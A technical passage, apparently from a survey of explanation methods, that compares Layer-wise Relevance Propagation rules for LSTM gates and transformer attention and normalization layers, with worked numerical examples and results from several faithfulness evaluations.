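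Adding a gate to a signal is also odd, since the two measure different things. Doubling the signal and halving the weights applied to the product leaves the network's function unchanged, but the gate's share under LRP-prop and LRP-abs falls from 38% to 24%.

The sources differ on which values to add in the proportional rule. The chapter writes the rule with its symbols for the weighted sums inside the two neurons, whereas Arras, Osman and colleagues use the neurons' values after activation, as the table does. The difference is large. A gate of 0.5 has a weighted sum of exactly zero, so the chapter's formula, taken literally, would give it no relevance.

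Any relevance a gate receives must then pass back through the gate's sigmoid, where the ratio of activation to weighted sum is again unbounded when the gate is about half open. LRP-all avoids this problem by assigning no relevance to the gates.

### One step backwards

Consider the last step of an LSTM with a single cell, whose hidden state has received a relevance of 2 from the output layer. The forget gate is 0.8, the previous cell state 0.75, the input gate 0.5 and the candidate input 0.8, so $c_t = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1$. Under LRP-all, with no stabilizer, the relevance moves as follows:

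1. The hidden state is the output gate times $\tanh(c_t)$. The gate gets nothing and $\tanh(c_t)$ gets 2.
2. Relevance passes unchanged through tanh, so the cell state gets 2.
3. The cell state is a sum of 0.6 and 0.4, so the two products get 1.2 and 0.8.
4. The forget and input gates get nothing. The previous cell state gets 1.2 and the candidate input gets 0.8.
5. The weighted sum inside the candidate is 1.10, since $\tanh(1.10) = 0.8$. If 0.66 of it comes from the current word, 0.33 from the previous hidden state and 0.11 from the bias, they receive 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08.

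The current word keeps its 0.48. The previous hidden state passes its 0.24 on to the previous cell state, which now has $1.2 + 0.24 = 1.44$ to divide in the same way. For each entry of the vectors, the general formulas are

$$R_{c_t} = R_{h_t} + \frac{f_{t+1}\, c_t}{c_{t+1}}\, R_{c_{t+1}}, \qquad R_{g_t} = \frac{i_t\, g_t}{c_t}\, R_{c_t} .$$

At the last step, $R_{c_t}$ has only its first term. If the LSTM has several cells, a hidden state receives relevance from the candidate inputs of all of them.

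Arras and colleagues follow these formulas back through time, leaving out the route through earlier hidden states. The relevance of the candidate input $k$ steps before the end, $g_{T-k}$, is then

$$R_{g_{T-k}} = \big(f_T\, f_{T-1} \cdots f_{T-k+1}\big)\; i_{T-k}\, g_{T-k}\; \frac{R_{c_T}}{c_T} .$$

The last factor is the same for every step. The product of forget gates shrinks exponentially unless the gates are close to 1. With forget gates of 0.8, a word ten steps back keeps only 11% of its weight. I think this decay is mostly a correct description of the model, because the cell retains the same fraction of that word's contribution, though the chapter treats the decay as a problem for explanations.

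The formulas also show that LRP-all differs from gradient × input in two places, the gates and the tanh units. If all gates are frozen at their current values, the tanh units are the only nonlinear functions left. At these units, LRP uses the ratio $\tanh(u)/u$, while the gradient uses the slope of tanh. At $u = 3$ the ratio is 0.33 and the slope is 0.01, so LRP gives far more credit to a saturated neuron. The tanh ratio never exceeds 1, whereas the sigmoid's ratio can grow without bound. Arras, Osman and colleagues point out that the equivalence of LRP and gradient × input for ReLU networks does not carry over to LSTMs.

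### What the biases and the stabilizer absorb

In the example, the candidate's bias absorbed 0.08 of the relevance, which is therefore missing from the explanation. Biases absorb relevance in this way at every step, in every cell, and in the output layer if it has a bias. The gate biases absorb none under LRP-all, because no relevance reaches them, but they do under the other three rules. The zero vectors at the start of the sequence add nothing to any sum, so the epsilon rule assigns them no relevance.

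The 2017 paper offers a way to keep this relevance. For a neuron $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$ with $N$ lower neurons, the message to neuron $i$ is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_i w_{ij} + \frac{1}{N}\big(\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j) + \delta\, b_j\big)}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\; R_j .$$

With $\delta = 1$, the numerators add up to the denominator, so all relevance goes to the lower neurons. If the current word and the previous hidden state count as one neuron each, each gets half of the bias's 0.08, and they end up with 0.52 and 0.28. With $\delta = 0$, the bias keeps its share. Arras and colleagues use $\delta = 0$ by default because it did slightly better in their word-deletion tests.

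In this version the stabilizer removes no relevance for either value of $\delta$, because the formula also spreads $\varepsilon$ over the lower neurons. The later papers put $\varepsilon$ only in the denominator, so a fraction $\varepsilon/(|z_j| + \varepsilon)$ is lost. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$ this loss is negligible unless the sum is tiny. But the stabilizer of 0.2 that LRP-prop needed removes 13% of the relevance at a single product with a gate of 0.5 and a signal of 0.8, and relevance flowing back to an early word passes through one such product per step.

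### The Deep Taylor argument for the gate rule

The 2017 paper defended its rule by intuition. The chapter derives it from Deep Taylor Decomposition. Let $z_g$ and $z_s$ be the weighted sums inside the gate and the signal. The relevance model for their product is

$$\hat R_p(z_g, z_s) = \sigma(z_g)\, \tanh(z_s)\, c_p ,$$

where $c_p$ is a constant, as in the relevance models for deep ReLU networks. A root needs one of the first two factors to be zero. The sigmoid never is, so every root has $z_s = 0$, and the nearest one is $(z_g, 0)$. The first-order terms at this root are

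$$R_{\text{gate}} = \sigma'(z_g)\,\tanh(0)\, c_p \,(z_g - z_g) = 0, \qquad R_{\text{signal}} = \sigma(z_g)\, c_p\, z_s .$$

The gate receives no relevance, whichever root is chosen, because the tanh factor is $\tanh(0) = 0$ at every root.

The expansion does not give the right amount of relevance when the signal passes through tanh. The signal should receive $\sigma(z_g)\tanh(z_s)\,c_p$, but the expansion assigns it $\sigma(z_g)\,z_s\,c_p$. For a gate value of 0.5, $\tanh(z_s) = 0.8$ and $c_p = 1$, it assigns 0.55 instead of 0.40. At $z_s = 3$, it assigns three times the correct amount. LRP-all passes on the correct total, so it departs from the expansion. The two agree exactly if the signal uses the identity or a ReLU instead of tanh, because the remainder is then zero. Many LSTMs use tanh, and for them the expansion supports the direction in which relevance flows, but the amount has to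 be justified by conservation.

The argument also needs $c_p$ to be constant. Arras and colleagues call this reasonable if the rule in the layer above produces relevance with the activation as a factor, as the epsilon rule does. But in an LSTM, $c_p$ contains the output gate and later forget gates, which depend on the same words as the signal. The derivation for deep ReLU networks made the same assumption and dropped the same terms.

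The result also depends on which variables one expands in. The chapter uses the weighted sum inside the gate, and no value of that sum makes the gate exactly zero. If one expands in the gate's value instead, a point where the gate is nearly closed and the signal is unchanged is almost a root, and expanding there gives nearly all the relevance to the gate. This is the opposite of LRP-all, which gives all the relevance to the signal. Only the small difference between a closed gate and a nearly closed one rules it out.

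RUDDER uses a Taylor expansion to justify a different rule, the proportional rule. It expands the product $x_1 x_2$ at a point $(a, a)$, where the first-order terms are $a(x_1 - a)$ and $a(x_2 - a)$. As $a$ goes to zero, their ratio approaches $x_1 : x_2$. Arjona-Medina and colleagues then rescale both factors to the range from 0 to 1 before applying the rule. But as in the earlier product example, the first-order terms vanish at the origin, so the whole product is left in the remainder. The ratio also depends on the path to the origin. Along the straight line from the actual values to the origin, the two terms are equal at every point, which gives LRP-half.

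Integrated gradients and Shapley values also split a product into equal halves when the reference is zero. The chapter nevertheless marks LRP-all as the only one of the four rules with a Deep Taylor derivation, although it shares four authors with RUDDER. This choice is defensible, because LRP-all's reference point is a true root and the vanishing expansion is a poor basis for a rule. But the derivation establishes less than the table entry suggests. LRP-all compares the product with a case where the gate is the same and the signal is zero, so it doesn't measure the gate's effect, which a user may want to know.

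### When the gate carries the information

Arras and colleagues built a small game in which this matters. An agent moves left or right along a line and can pick up a Moneybag and Coins. Only Coins collected after the Moneybag count, and the whole reward arrives at the end of the episode. They trained an LSTM to predict this reward from the sequence of states and actions, then redistributed the predicted reward over the individual steps.

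LRP-all gave relevance to the Coins and none to the Moneybag. The network had stored the Moneybag in its memory and used it to open the input gate of a cell that counted Coins, so this decisive event affected the prediction only through a gate. LRP-prop and LRP-half gave relevance to the Moneybag and to the moves that led to it.

A simplified example shows why a method that assigns relevance only to signals cannot get this right. The gate is 1 if the agent has the Moneybag and 0 otherwise, and the signal is the number of Coins, here 3. The prediction is $1 \cdot 3 = 3$. Removing either the Moneybag or the Coins reduces it to 0, so the model's behaviour gives no reason to credit only the Coins. LRP-all credits only the Coins because it treats the open gate as a constant.

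The chapter shows this for individual episodes, using a modified LSTM with sigmoids for both gate and signal. A product of two sigmoids has no root, so the Deep Taylor argument for LRP-all didn't apply to that LSTM. But the failure has a more general cause, and a tanh signal would not prevent it. Arras and colleagues suspect that standard LSTMs also store information in their gates, because LRP-all became less accurate on simple arithmetic when they added memory cells.

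It is hard to say how often this matters in ordinary text. A word that modifies others can still receive relevance, because the previous hidden state feeds the candidate input as well as the gates. In the sentiment classifier, for example, "not" receives relevance whose sign changes with the words that follow. But LRP-all misses any influence a word has through the gates, and the explanation doesn't show how large that influence is.

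### Changing the LSTM instead of the rule

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also approached the problem from the other side and changed the network so that relevance would be easier to follow. For use with LRP, the appendix to RUDDER recommends these changes:

- Fix the forget gate at 1, so that early steps don't fade.
- Replace tanh in the candidate input with a positive function, a sigmoid scaled by 2, 3 or 4. Contributions to the cell then can't cancel.
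- Give the candidate input and the input gate negative biases. Otherwise the cell state, which can now only grow, would drift upwards even when nothing happens.
- Connect the candidate only to the current input, and the gates only to earlier outputs of the cells. Relevance then reaches the input by a single route.

With the gates treated as weights, the relevance of each step has a closed form:

$$R_{g_t} = \frac{i_t\, g_t}{\sum_{\tau=1}^{T} i_\tau\, g_\tau}\; R_{h_T} .$$

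If three time steps add 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to the cell and the cell's relevance is 2, the steps receive relevance of 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6. Evidence against the prediction can appear only in a separate cell whose output has a negative weight.

The formula assigns no relevance to the gates, but according to the appendix a network may still use them, which "may lead to inconsistencies". The Moneybag network, which had no output gate, was of this type. Letting relevance into its gates also has a drawback, because a small amount got stuck in the input gate at the first time step. This makes sense, since that gate's only inputs are earlier outputs. These are all zero at the first step, so all the relevance the gate receives goes to its bias.

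The positive candidate input also moves the cancellation into the weighted sum inside the candidate. Suppose the current input contributes 3.1 to this sum and the bias contributes −3. The sum is 0.1, so the epsilon rule would give the input 31 times the candidate's relevance and the bias −30 times. RUDDER can skip this step because it needs only one number per time step and each candidate depends on a single time step, but the step is necessary for finding the relevance of individual features.

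The chapter also describes an LSTM without an output gate and one with no gates at all. Removing the output gate helps because it can hide a contribution until much later. Removing every gate avoids the question of how to divide relevance between the factors of a product. An LSTM with no gates can still solve some sequential problems because different cells can respond to different moments, but the simpler networks may need more cells for the same task. None of these designs helps explain an LSTM that someone else has already trained.

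For RUDDER itself, Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer prediction differences to LRP. They train the LSTM to predict the final reward at every step and credit each action with the change in the prediction. LRP uses the whole sequence, so the credit for an action can depend on what happened after it, and they expected this to make the redistributed rewards too variable to learn from efficiently.

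## How accurate are the explanations of recurrent networks?

Only experiments can show how much accuracy LRP-all loses by giving gates no relevance. They should test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model used, rather than plausible, meaning that it makes sense to a person. In an example of the difference from Poerner and colleagues, a newsgroup classifier put a message under electronics, and LRP gave relevance to the surname "Kolstad". The human annotator had not marked the name, but 11 of its 13 occurrences in the corpus are in electronics posts, so the model had probably learned it as a clue.

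### Deleting words from film reviews

In 2017, Arras and colleagues tested LRP-all on the sentiment classifier described in the previous section, which assigned 46.3% of test sentences from film reviews to the correct one of five classes. They compared LRP-all only with sensitivity analysis.

One experiment adapted pixel-flipping to text by deleting up to five words from each of the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words, setting the deleted words' embeddings to zero. In correctly classified sentences, it deleted the words most relevant to the true class first. In misclassified sentences, it started with the least relevant words, so accuracy should rise if the explanation is good. LRP did better than sensitivity analysis in both cases, and sensitivity analysis did worse than random deletion on the misclassified sentences.

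Sensitivity analysis had little chance of doing best in the second test. Its scores are squares, so the lowest ones go to words with no influence, such as "of" and "in", rather than to words that count against the true class. Arras and colleagues also listed the words with the highest relevance for "very positive". LRP's list included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", while the list from sensitivity analysis included "broken-down" and "lackadaisical". This is evidence that LRP's explanations are plausible, but its list also contained "wall", and the list doesn't show whether the explanation was wrong or the model had learned something odd.

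Two years later, Arras and colleagues repeated the deletion test with stronger baselines. One was occlusion, which sets a word to zero and records how the output changes. Another was contextual decomposition, which splits the LSTM's states into a part due to one word and a part due to all the others. They deleted up to three words and rescaled the results so that random deletion scored 0 and occlusion based on class probabilities scored 100.

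When the most relevant words were deleted first, LRP-all scored 97, contextual decomposition 92, gradient × input 66 and sensitivity analysis 35. LRP with the other three gate rules scored 15 or less. Standard deviations were as high as 16, so LRP-all, contextual decomposition and occlusion were effectively tied. Occlusion had an advantage because it ranks words by nearly the same operation that the test uses. LRP-all matched it with a single backward pass, whereas occlusion needs a separate run of the model for every word.

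LRP clearly lost when the least relevant words were deleted first, scoring 49, about the same as occlusion based on the raw class score (50). Both methods explain only the true class's score, but accuracy depends on which of the five class scores is highest. A word can make the model choose the wrong class by raising another class's score, and an explanation of the true class's score doesn't include that effect.

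In the book chapter, Arras and colleagues extended the test to five deletions, and LRP-prop, LRP-abs and LRP-half again did little better than random deletion. The choice of gate rule therefore matters a great deal. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* had used plain gradients at the gates. When the same group deleted words from reviews, LRP lagged behind occlusion and gradient × input, according to Poerner and colleagues. LRP-all uses a different gate rule, so that result doesn't count against it.

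The 2019 study also built a vector for each sentence by weighting its word embeddings by relevance and adding them up. LRP's vectors separated the sentiment classes most cleanly on a two-dimensional plot. This is poor evidence that the explanations are accurate, because Arras and colleagues computed relevance for each sentence's true class, so the vectors already contained information about the label.

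A smaller check is more convincing. The model had misclassified "it never fails to engage us" as negative, and the heatmap suggested that "never" had not affected the result. The researchers then tested "fails to engage us", which the model also classified as negative. Consistent with the heatmap, removing "never" did not change the classification.

### Sums with a known answer

Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers in a longer sequence, to test whether relevance scores have the right size as well as the right ranking. Each time step has two entries, one of which is zero. At two random steps, $a$ and $b$, the first entry holds the number, $n_a$ or $n_b$. At all other steps, the second entry holds it. The target is $n_a + n_b$ or $n_a - n_b$, so the correct relevance is $n_a$ at step $a$, plus or minus $n_b$ at step $b$, and zero elsewhere.

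They trained 50 networks for each task, each with a single memory cell and 17 parameters, on sequences of 4 to 10 steps. They then tested the explanations on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. On addition, LRP-all, gradient × input, occlusion and contextual decomposition all gave relevances that correlated almost perfectly with the two numbers. Subtraction separated them (all values are percentages):

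| Method | Correlation with $n_a$ | Correlation with $n_b$ | Relevance on the two marked steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 100 | −100 | 100 |
| LRP-all | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Gradient × input | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
| LRP-half | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| LRP-abs | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
| LRP-prop | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |

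Spreading relevance evenly over 13 or 14 steps would put about 15% of it on the two marked steps. LRP-prop and LRP-abs did no better.

LRP-all did not meaningfully outperform gradient × input, and this task could hardly have shown a difference between them. The target is a linear function of the two numbers, so if a network has learned it well, the derivative with respect to $n_a$ is 1 and gradient × input returns $n_a$ whatever happens inside the network. Because LRP works through the gates and cells, its success is stronger evidence for its rules.

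Occlusion's failure is harder to interpret. Arras and colleagues suggest that the network's output is disrupted when one of the two marked numbers is missing. That doesn't explain why three quarters of occlusion's relevance fell on unmarked steps, since removing one of those leaves both marked numbers in place. A more likely cause is that occlusion sets a step to zero, and no all-zero step occurred in training. The network does respond to such a step, so occlusion may describe the model's behaviour correctly even though its relevances don't match the arithmetic.

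The task determines the known answer, but a network can compute that answer in more than one way. For example, the larger networks mentioned in the previous section may have stored numbers in their gates. Arras and colleagues add that the same can happen on addition if all the numbers are positive. They call the task a sanity check that a method should pass before anyone trusts it on harder problems.

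### Hybrid documents and verbs

Poerner and colleagues, who did not help develop LRP, made the widest comparison. They tested LSTMs, gated recurrent units (GRUs, which are similar to LSTMs but simpler), two quasi-recurrent networks that combine convolution with gates, and a convolutional network. They applied LRP with the LRP-all treatment of gates.

The first test used hybrid documents, made by shuffling sentences from different documents and joining them in groups of ten. The sentences came from Yelp reviews, labelled positive or negative, or from 20 newsgroups. A classifier assigned a class to each hybrid document. An explanation counted as a hit if the word with the highest relevance came from a document of that class.

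The second test used sentences from Wikipedia, cut off before a verb. The network predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural, and an explanation scored a hit if its most relevant word was the verb's subject. These are the hit rates for GRUs and LSTMs, in per cent, with the verb test limited to correct predictions:

| Method | Yelp, GRU | Yelp, LSTM | News, GRU | News, LSTM | Verb, GRU | Verb, LSTM |
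|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 92 | 91 | 82 | 79 | 90 | 86 |
| DeepLIFT | 91 | 94 | 82 | 78 | 91 | 85 |
| LIMSSE | 94 | 93 | 85 | 83 | 62 | 67 |
| Cell decomposition | 79 | 92 | 75 | 77 | 84 | 86 |
| Integrated gradients | 84 | 85 | 81 | 60 | 90 | 78 |
| Gradient × input | 88 | 81 | 79 | 59 | 81 | 73 |
| Occlusion, one word | 80 | 74 | 78 | 60 | 91 | 86 |
| Random word | 69 | 70 | 20 | 22 | 27 | 27 |

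DeepLIFT resembles LRP but explains how the model's output differs from its output on a reference input, here all zeros. LIMSSE, which Poerner and colleagues introduced in the same paper, runs the model on 3,000 short substrings and fits a linear model to the outputs. Cell decomposition credits each word with the change it makes to the memory cell's contribution to the final score.

In the hybrid-document test, LIMSSE scored slightly higher than LRP on all four GRU and LSTM models in the table. But it did badly on verbs, because its substrings have at most six words and so it can't detect that a verb depends on a subject further away. Always choosing the last word before the verb would have done as well, scoring about 66%. LRP and DeepLIFT were close to the top in both tests, and Poerner and colleagues recommend them for this consistency.

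LRP did less well when an LSTM predicted the wrong verb form, which is when a user would most want an explanation. In these cases, a hit meant that the most relevant word was any noun whose grammatical number matched the predicted verb form. LRP's hit rate was 52%, compared with 57% for cell decomposition and 55% for LIMSSE.

Neither test fully separates faithful from plausible explanations. In a hybrid document, any word from the correct fragment counts as a hit, even if it had no effect on the model's prediction. A positive review may also contain negative sentences. In the verb test, Poerner and colleagues mention the phrase "few if any events in history", where "few" is a reasonable clue to a plural verb but counts as a miss.

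They also tested plausibility on 188 newsgroup messages in which a person had listed the relevant words. For the LSTM, LIMSSE reached 76% and LRP 74%, but gradient × input reached only 14%. Finding "Kolstad" would count against a method in this test, which compares the method's choices with the person's list.

### When the subject is not the evidence

The verb test assumes that a network that gets the verb right has used the subject. Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, instead assumed that LRP is reliable and used it to test whether an LSTM language model identifies subjects. LRP started from the difference between the scores of the two verb forms.

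Hao used sentences built from ten fixed templates. The share of cases in which the subject had the most relevance (positive or negative) ranged from 16% to 65% across the templates. This share had a correlation of 0.65 with the model's accuracy, which Hao takes as evidence that the model succeeds by finding the subject. With only ten templates, that evidence is suggestive at best.

Results on some templates also count against the assumption behind the verb test. For sentences like "The farmers smile and swim", the model chose the second verb correctly 99% of the time, but the subject had the most relevance in only 25% of cases. According to Hao, this is because the first verb already shows the number. If so, a faithful explanation would be scored as a miss under Poerner and colleagues' criterion.

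The results for the simplest template are more troubling for LRP. This template consists of a determiner and a noun, as in "The senators", followed by the verb to predict. The model was always right, but in 35% of cases LRP assigned more relevance to "The" than to the noun, even though "The" carries no information about number. Hao suggests that the determiner adjusts the strength of the noun's contribution. But LRP may equally have assigned the relevance incorrectly, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because Hao used LRP to judge the model.

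One finding did lead to an independent check. In sentences such as "The officers that the parents like", the word "like" received far more relevance than other verbs. Hao removed all sentences containing "like" or "likes", and accuracy on this template rose only from 69% to 71%. Accuracy rose much more where "like" was one of the verb forms to be predicted, for example from 81% to 95% on one template. The heatmap had drawn attention to a word that caused errors, but it couldn't show that most of them occurred when the word was to be predicted, because words to be predicted aren't inputs and receive no relevance.

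### Networks built by hand

Setting a network's weights by hand, instead of training it, removes the uncertainty about what it does. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built four LSTMs this way and used them to compare LRP with occlusion, the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Every method failed on at least one network.

The first network decides whether a string has more a's than b's. Its memory cell goes up by a fixed amount for each a and down by the same amount for each b, so all letters should get relevance of equal size, with opposite signs for a and b. For the string aabbb, LRP gave relevance only to the last b. After aabb the cell is back at zero, and a state of zero receives no relevance, so none is passed back to the earlier letters.

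This is a numerical fault more than a fault of the rule. The intermediate states cancel in the previous section's closed formula for the cell, so the formula gives the expected answer here, but computing one step at a time with a stabilizer does not. Hao confirmed the cause by opening the gates less fully, so that the cell did not return exactly to zero. With gates at 0.999, the network's accuracy was 100% and 22% of test strings had blank prefixes. With gates at 0.982, only 0.2% of the strings had them, but accuracy fell to 90.1%.

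Two other networks check whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an a with a b somewhere after it. They always give the same answers but work differently. One keeps counters, and the other moves between a fixed set of states and clears its memory at every step. Hao removed the most relevant letter again and again until no pair was left, and recorded how much of the string had gone, in per cent (less is better):

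| Method | Counter network | State network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Random | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Plain gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |

On the counter network, LRP gave relevance to the b but not to the a before it, because only the b increases the counter for the pair. The a makes that increase possible, like the Moneybag in the earlier game. On the state network, LRP gave relevance only to the last letter and did no better than chance. Integrated gradients came close to the optimum on the counter network, although it did worse than LRP on trained LSTMs in most of Poerner and colleagues' tests.

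LRP was the best method on the fourth network, which reads a string of brackets and predicts the next closing bracket. It assigned the most relevance to the bracket that needs closing and progressively less to the other open brackets, consistent with the powers of two that Hao used as weights. The gradient methods returned zero everywhere because the network's units were saturated.

These tests come closest to measuring faithfulness, because Hao knew what each network computed. But trained LSTMs may be less saturated and may work differently, so the tests don't measure how often the same failures occur in them.

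### Newer tests of recurrent models

Different methods can give very different explanations of the same LSTM. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) applied LRP and five other methods to an LSTM that detects vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, and each method produced a different set of ten most relevant features. In one example, the code passed the wrong size to a call that copies memory. LIME highlighted that call, while integrated gradients highlighted an earlier call that fills a buffer. LIME's explanation looks better to a programmer, but the model may have relied on the earlier call.

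The more recent tests mostly compare methods other than LRP, so they do little to change its earlier ranking. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026) explains an LSTM that predicts how many more cycles an engine will last. Deleting the 20% of input values with the highest attribution changed the prediction by about 35 cycles for both integrated gradients and occlusion, and by 13 for attention weights. The attention weights came from a different model, a transformer, so the explanation methods may not be the only reason for the gap.

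Adding noise to the inputs barely changed any of the explanations. Retraining the LSTM from a different random start changed them much more. The rank correlation between runs was 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. A pattern that an engineer sees in one heatmap may therefore come from the random start of training rather than from the engines.

*DeepFaith* (2025) includes tests on LSTMs that classify film reviews and news articles. Its explanation method was more faithful than every baseline on the reviews and matched the best baseline on the news articles.

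*HydroTuring* (2026) tests hydrological models against physical expectations instead of scoring explanations. An LSTM for flood forecasting failed 6 of the 11 tests that applied to it. In one of them, adding 120 mm of rain lowered the predicted runoff on some later days. A faithful explanation of those predictions might have to assign negative relevance to rain. A hydrologist would probably reject that explanation as implausible, even though the model would be at fault.

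Most current language models are transformers, so the rankings for LSTMs and GRUs are largely of historical interest. For current architectures, *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) found LRP the most faithful method on three models of gene activity, two of them built on language models. However, it had used the same evaluation to choose the best combination of LRP rules for each model.

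## Does the same reasoning extend to attention and state-space models?

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, have no LSTM gates, but they too multiply one computed quantity by another. Their attention layers let each token (a word or part of a word) gather information from other tokens. Every token has a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The dot product of token $j$'s query with token $i$'s key, divided by a constant, gives a score $z_{ji}$. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is a weighted sum of the values:

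$$A_{ji} = \frac{e^{z_{ji}}}{\sum_{i'} e^{z_{ji'}}}, \qquad O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji} V_{ip},$$

where $p$ runs over the entries of a value vector. The weight $A_{ji}$ acts as a gate and the value $V_{ip}$ as the signal.

Transformers also contain normalization layers, which divide the activations by their standard deviation or a similar measure of their size. The divisor depends on the input, so the result is another product of two quantities that both carry information about the input.

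### One attention step, two answers

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, hold the attention weights constant when they explain a prediction. The attention step then becomes a linear layer, and the usual rule gives

$$R_{A_{ji}} = 0, \qquad R_{V_{ip}} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{O_{jp}}\, R_{O_{jp}} .$$

This is equivalent to the LSTM rule LRP-all, which assigns all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) also point out this equivalence in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*.

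*AttnLRP* splits every product equally. Leaving out the stabilizer, its rule is

$$R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\, R_{O_{jp}}, \qquad R_{V_{ip}} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\, R_{O_{jp}} .$$

This is the LSTM rule LRP-half. The weights' share then passes back through the softmax to the scores,

$$R_{z_{ji}} = z_{ji}\Big(R_{A_{ji}} - A_{ji}\sum_{i'} R_{A_{ji'}}\Big),$$

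and a second equal split divides it between queries and keys.

Suppose one query attends to two tokens with scores of 1.10 and 0, which give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the values are 2 and −2, the output is $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$. With an output relevance of 1, the two methods give:

| Method | First weight | Second weight | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant weights | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
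| Equal split | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

Under the equal split, the weights receive 0.5 in total. The softmax rule passes 0.41 of this to the first score and nothing to the second, which is zero. The remaining 0.09 is lost. *AttnLRP* defends this loss by comparing it to a bias, since a softmax gives positive weights even when all its inputs are zero.

The loss can be much larger. If both values were 2, the output would be 2 whatever the weights. The softmax rule then correctly gives both scores zero relevance, but it doesn't return the weights' share to the values, so half the relevance is lost. The scores' relevances also change when the same constant is added to both scores, even though the weights stay the same. Adding 1, for example, changes the relevances from 0.41 and 0 to 0.79 and −0.38. A bias in the keys can cause such a shift.

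Holding the attention weights constant avoids these problems, but a query then never receives relevance. A token that matters only because it directs attention elsewhere therefore gets none, just as the Moneybag got none in the LSTM game.

### Normalization and position

Gradient × input fails badly at normalization layers. Doubling all the inputs to such a layer leaves its output almost unchanged, so the gradient in that direction is close to zero and the relevances nearly cancel. Ali and colleagues show that the fraction of relevance that survives is

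$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, about a millionth is left. They therefore hold the divisor constant as well, which makes the layer linear. *AttnLRP* does the same under the name of the identity rule: each activation keeps the relevance of its normalized version.

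Neither method accounts for a token's position, which a transformer encodes separately from the token's identity. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing LRP rules for transformers overlook this encoding, so they violate conservation and miss relevance that belongs to position.

### Which rule explains transformers better?

Ali and colleagues tested their two rules separately. They began with a text of "unknown" tokens, restored the real tokens in order of relevance, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability (higher is better):

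| Dataset | Gradient × input | Constant weights | Constant divisor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Emotions in tweets | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |

Most of the improvement comes from normalization. The rule borrowed from LSTMs, when used alone, slightly improves the results on two of these datasets and slightly worsens them on the third.

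*AttnLRP* did better than constant weights on larger models. Its test removes tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measures the area between the two resulting curves. A larger area is better. For LLaMa 2-7b predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, *AttnLRP* scored 10.93, constant weights 7.85 and gradient × input 0.18. On IMDB, *AttnLRP* scored 2.50 and constant weights 1.72.

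A second test used questions about a passage of text and counted how often the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer. On Flan-T5-XL, *AttnLRP* scored 94% and constant weights scored 91%. On Mixtral 8x7b, *AttnLRP* scored 96% and constant weights scored 50%. This test measures plausibility, because it assumes that the model found its answer where a person would.

The new attention rules account for less than half of the Mixtral gap. An ablation started from constant weights and replaced the rules for one kind of layer at a time. The new attention rules raised the result from 50% to 70%, those for gated feed-forward layers raised it to 78%, and those for the router, which weights the model's expert subnetworks, raised it to 96%. Ali and colleagues had not discussed gated or routing layers. *AttnLRP* extended their method to these layers by holding the gates constant, so part of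 the baseline was its own extension.

For image transformers, the attention rule hardly matters. On ViT-B-16, *AttnLRP* scored 6.19 and treating the attention weights as constant scored 6.06 when both used the gamma rule in the ordinary linear layers. With the epsilon rule in those layers, treating the weights as constant scored only 2.53.

It is surprising that an equal split works, since LRP-half did little better than random deletion on LSTMs. One likely reason for the poor LSTM result is that a gate has to pass its share back through a sigmoid, where relevance can grow without limit. *AttnLRP* reports a similar problem when relevance is passed unchanged through the softmax. In one example, relevances reached about $10^{15}$, while those from AttnLRP and from constant weights stayed between −4 and 4. AttnLRP's softmax rule avoids this because a score of zero never receives relevance.

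*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reaches a different ranking using leave-one-out, a test that occludes one token at a time. On BERT models that classify film reviews, relevance scores computed with constant attention weights agreed with leave-one-out better than those from *AttnLRP*. Holding the weights constant helped most in the middle and late layers, while *AttnLRP*'s treatment of products could do better in early ones. The two tests need not favour the same method, because a token whose information also appears elsewhere can matter little when removed alone but a lot when removed with others.

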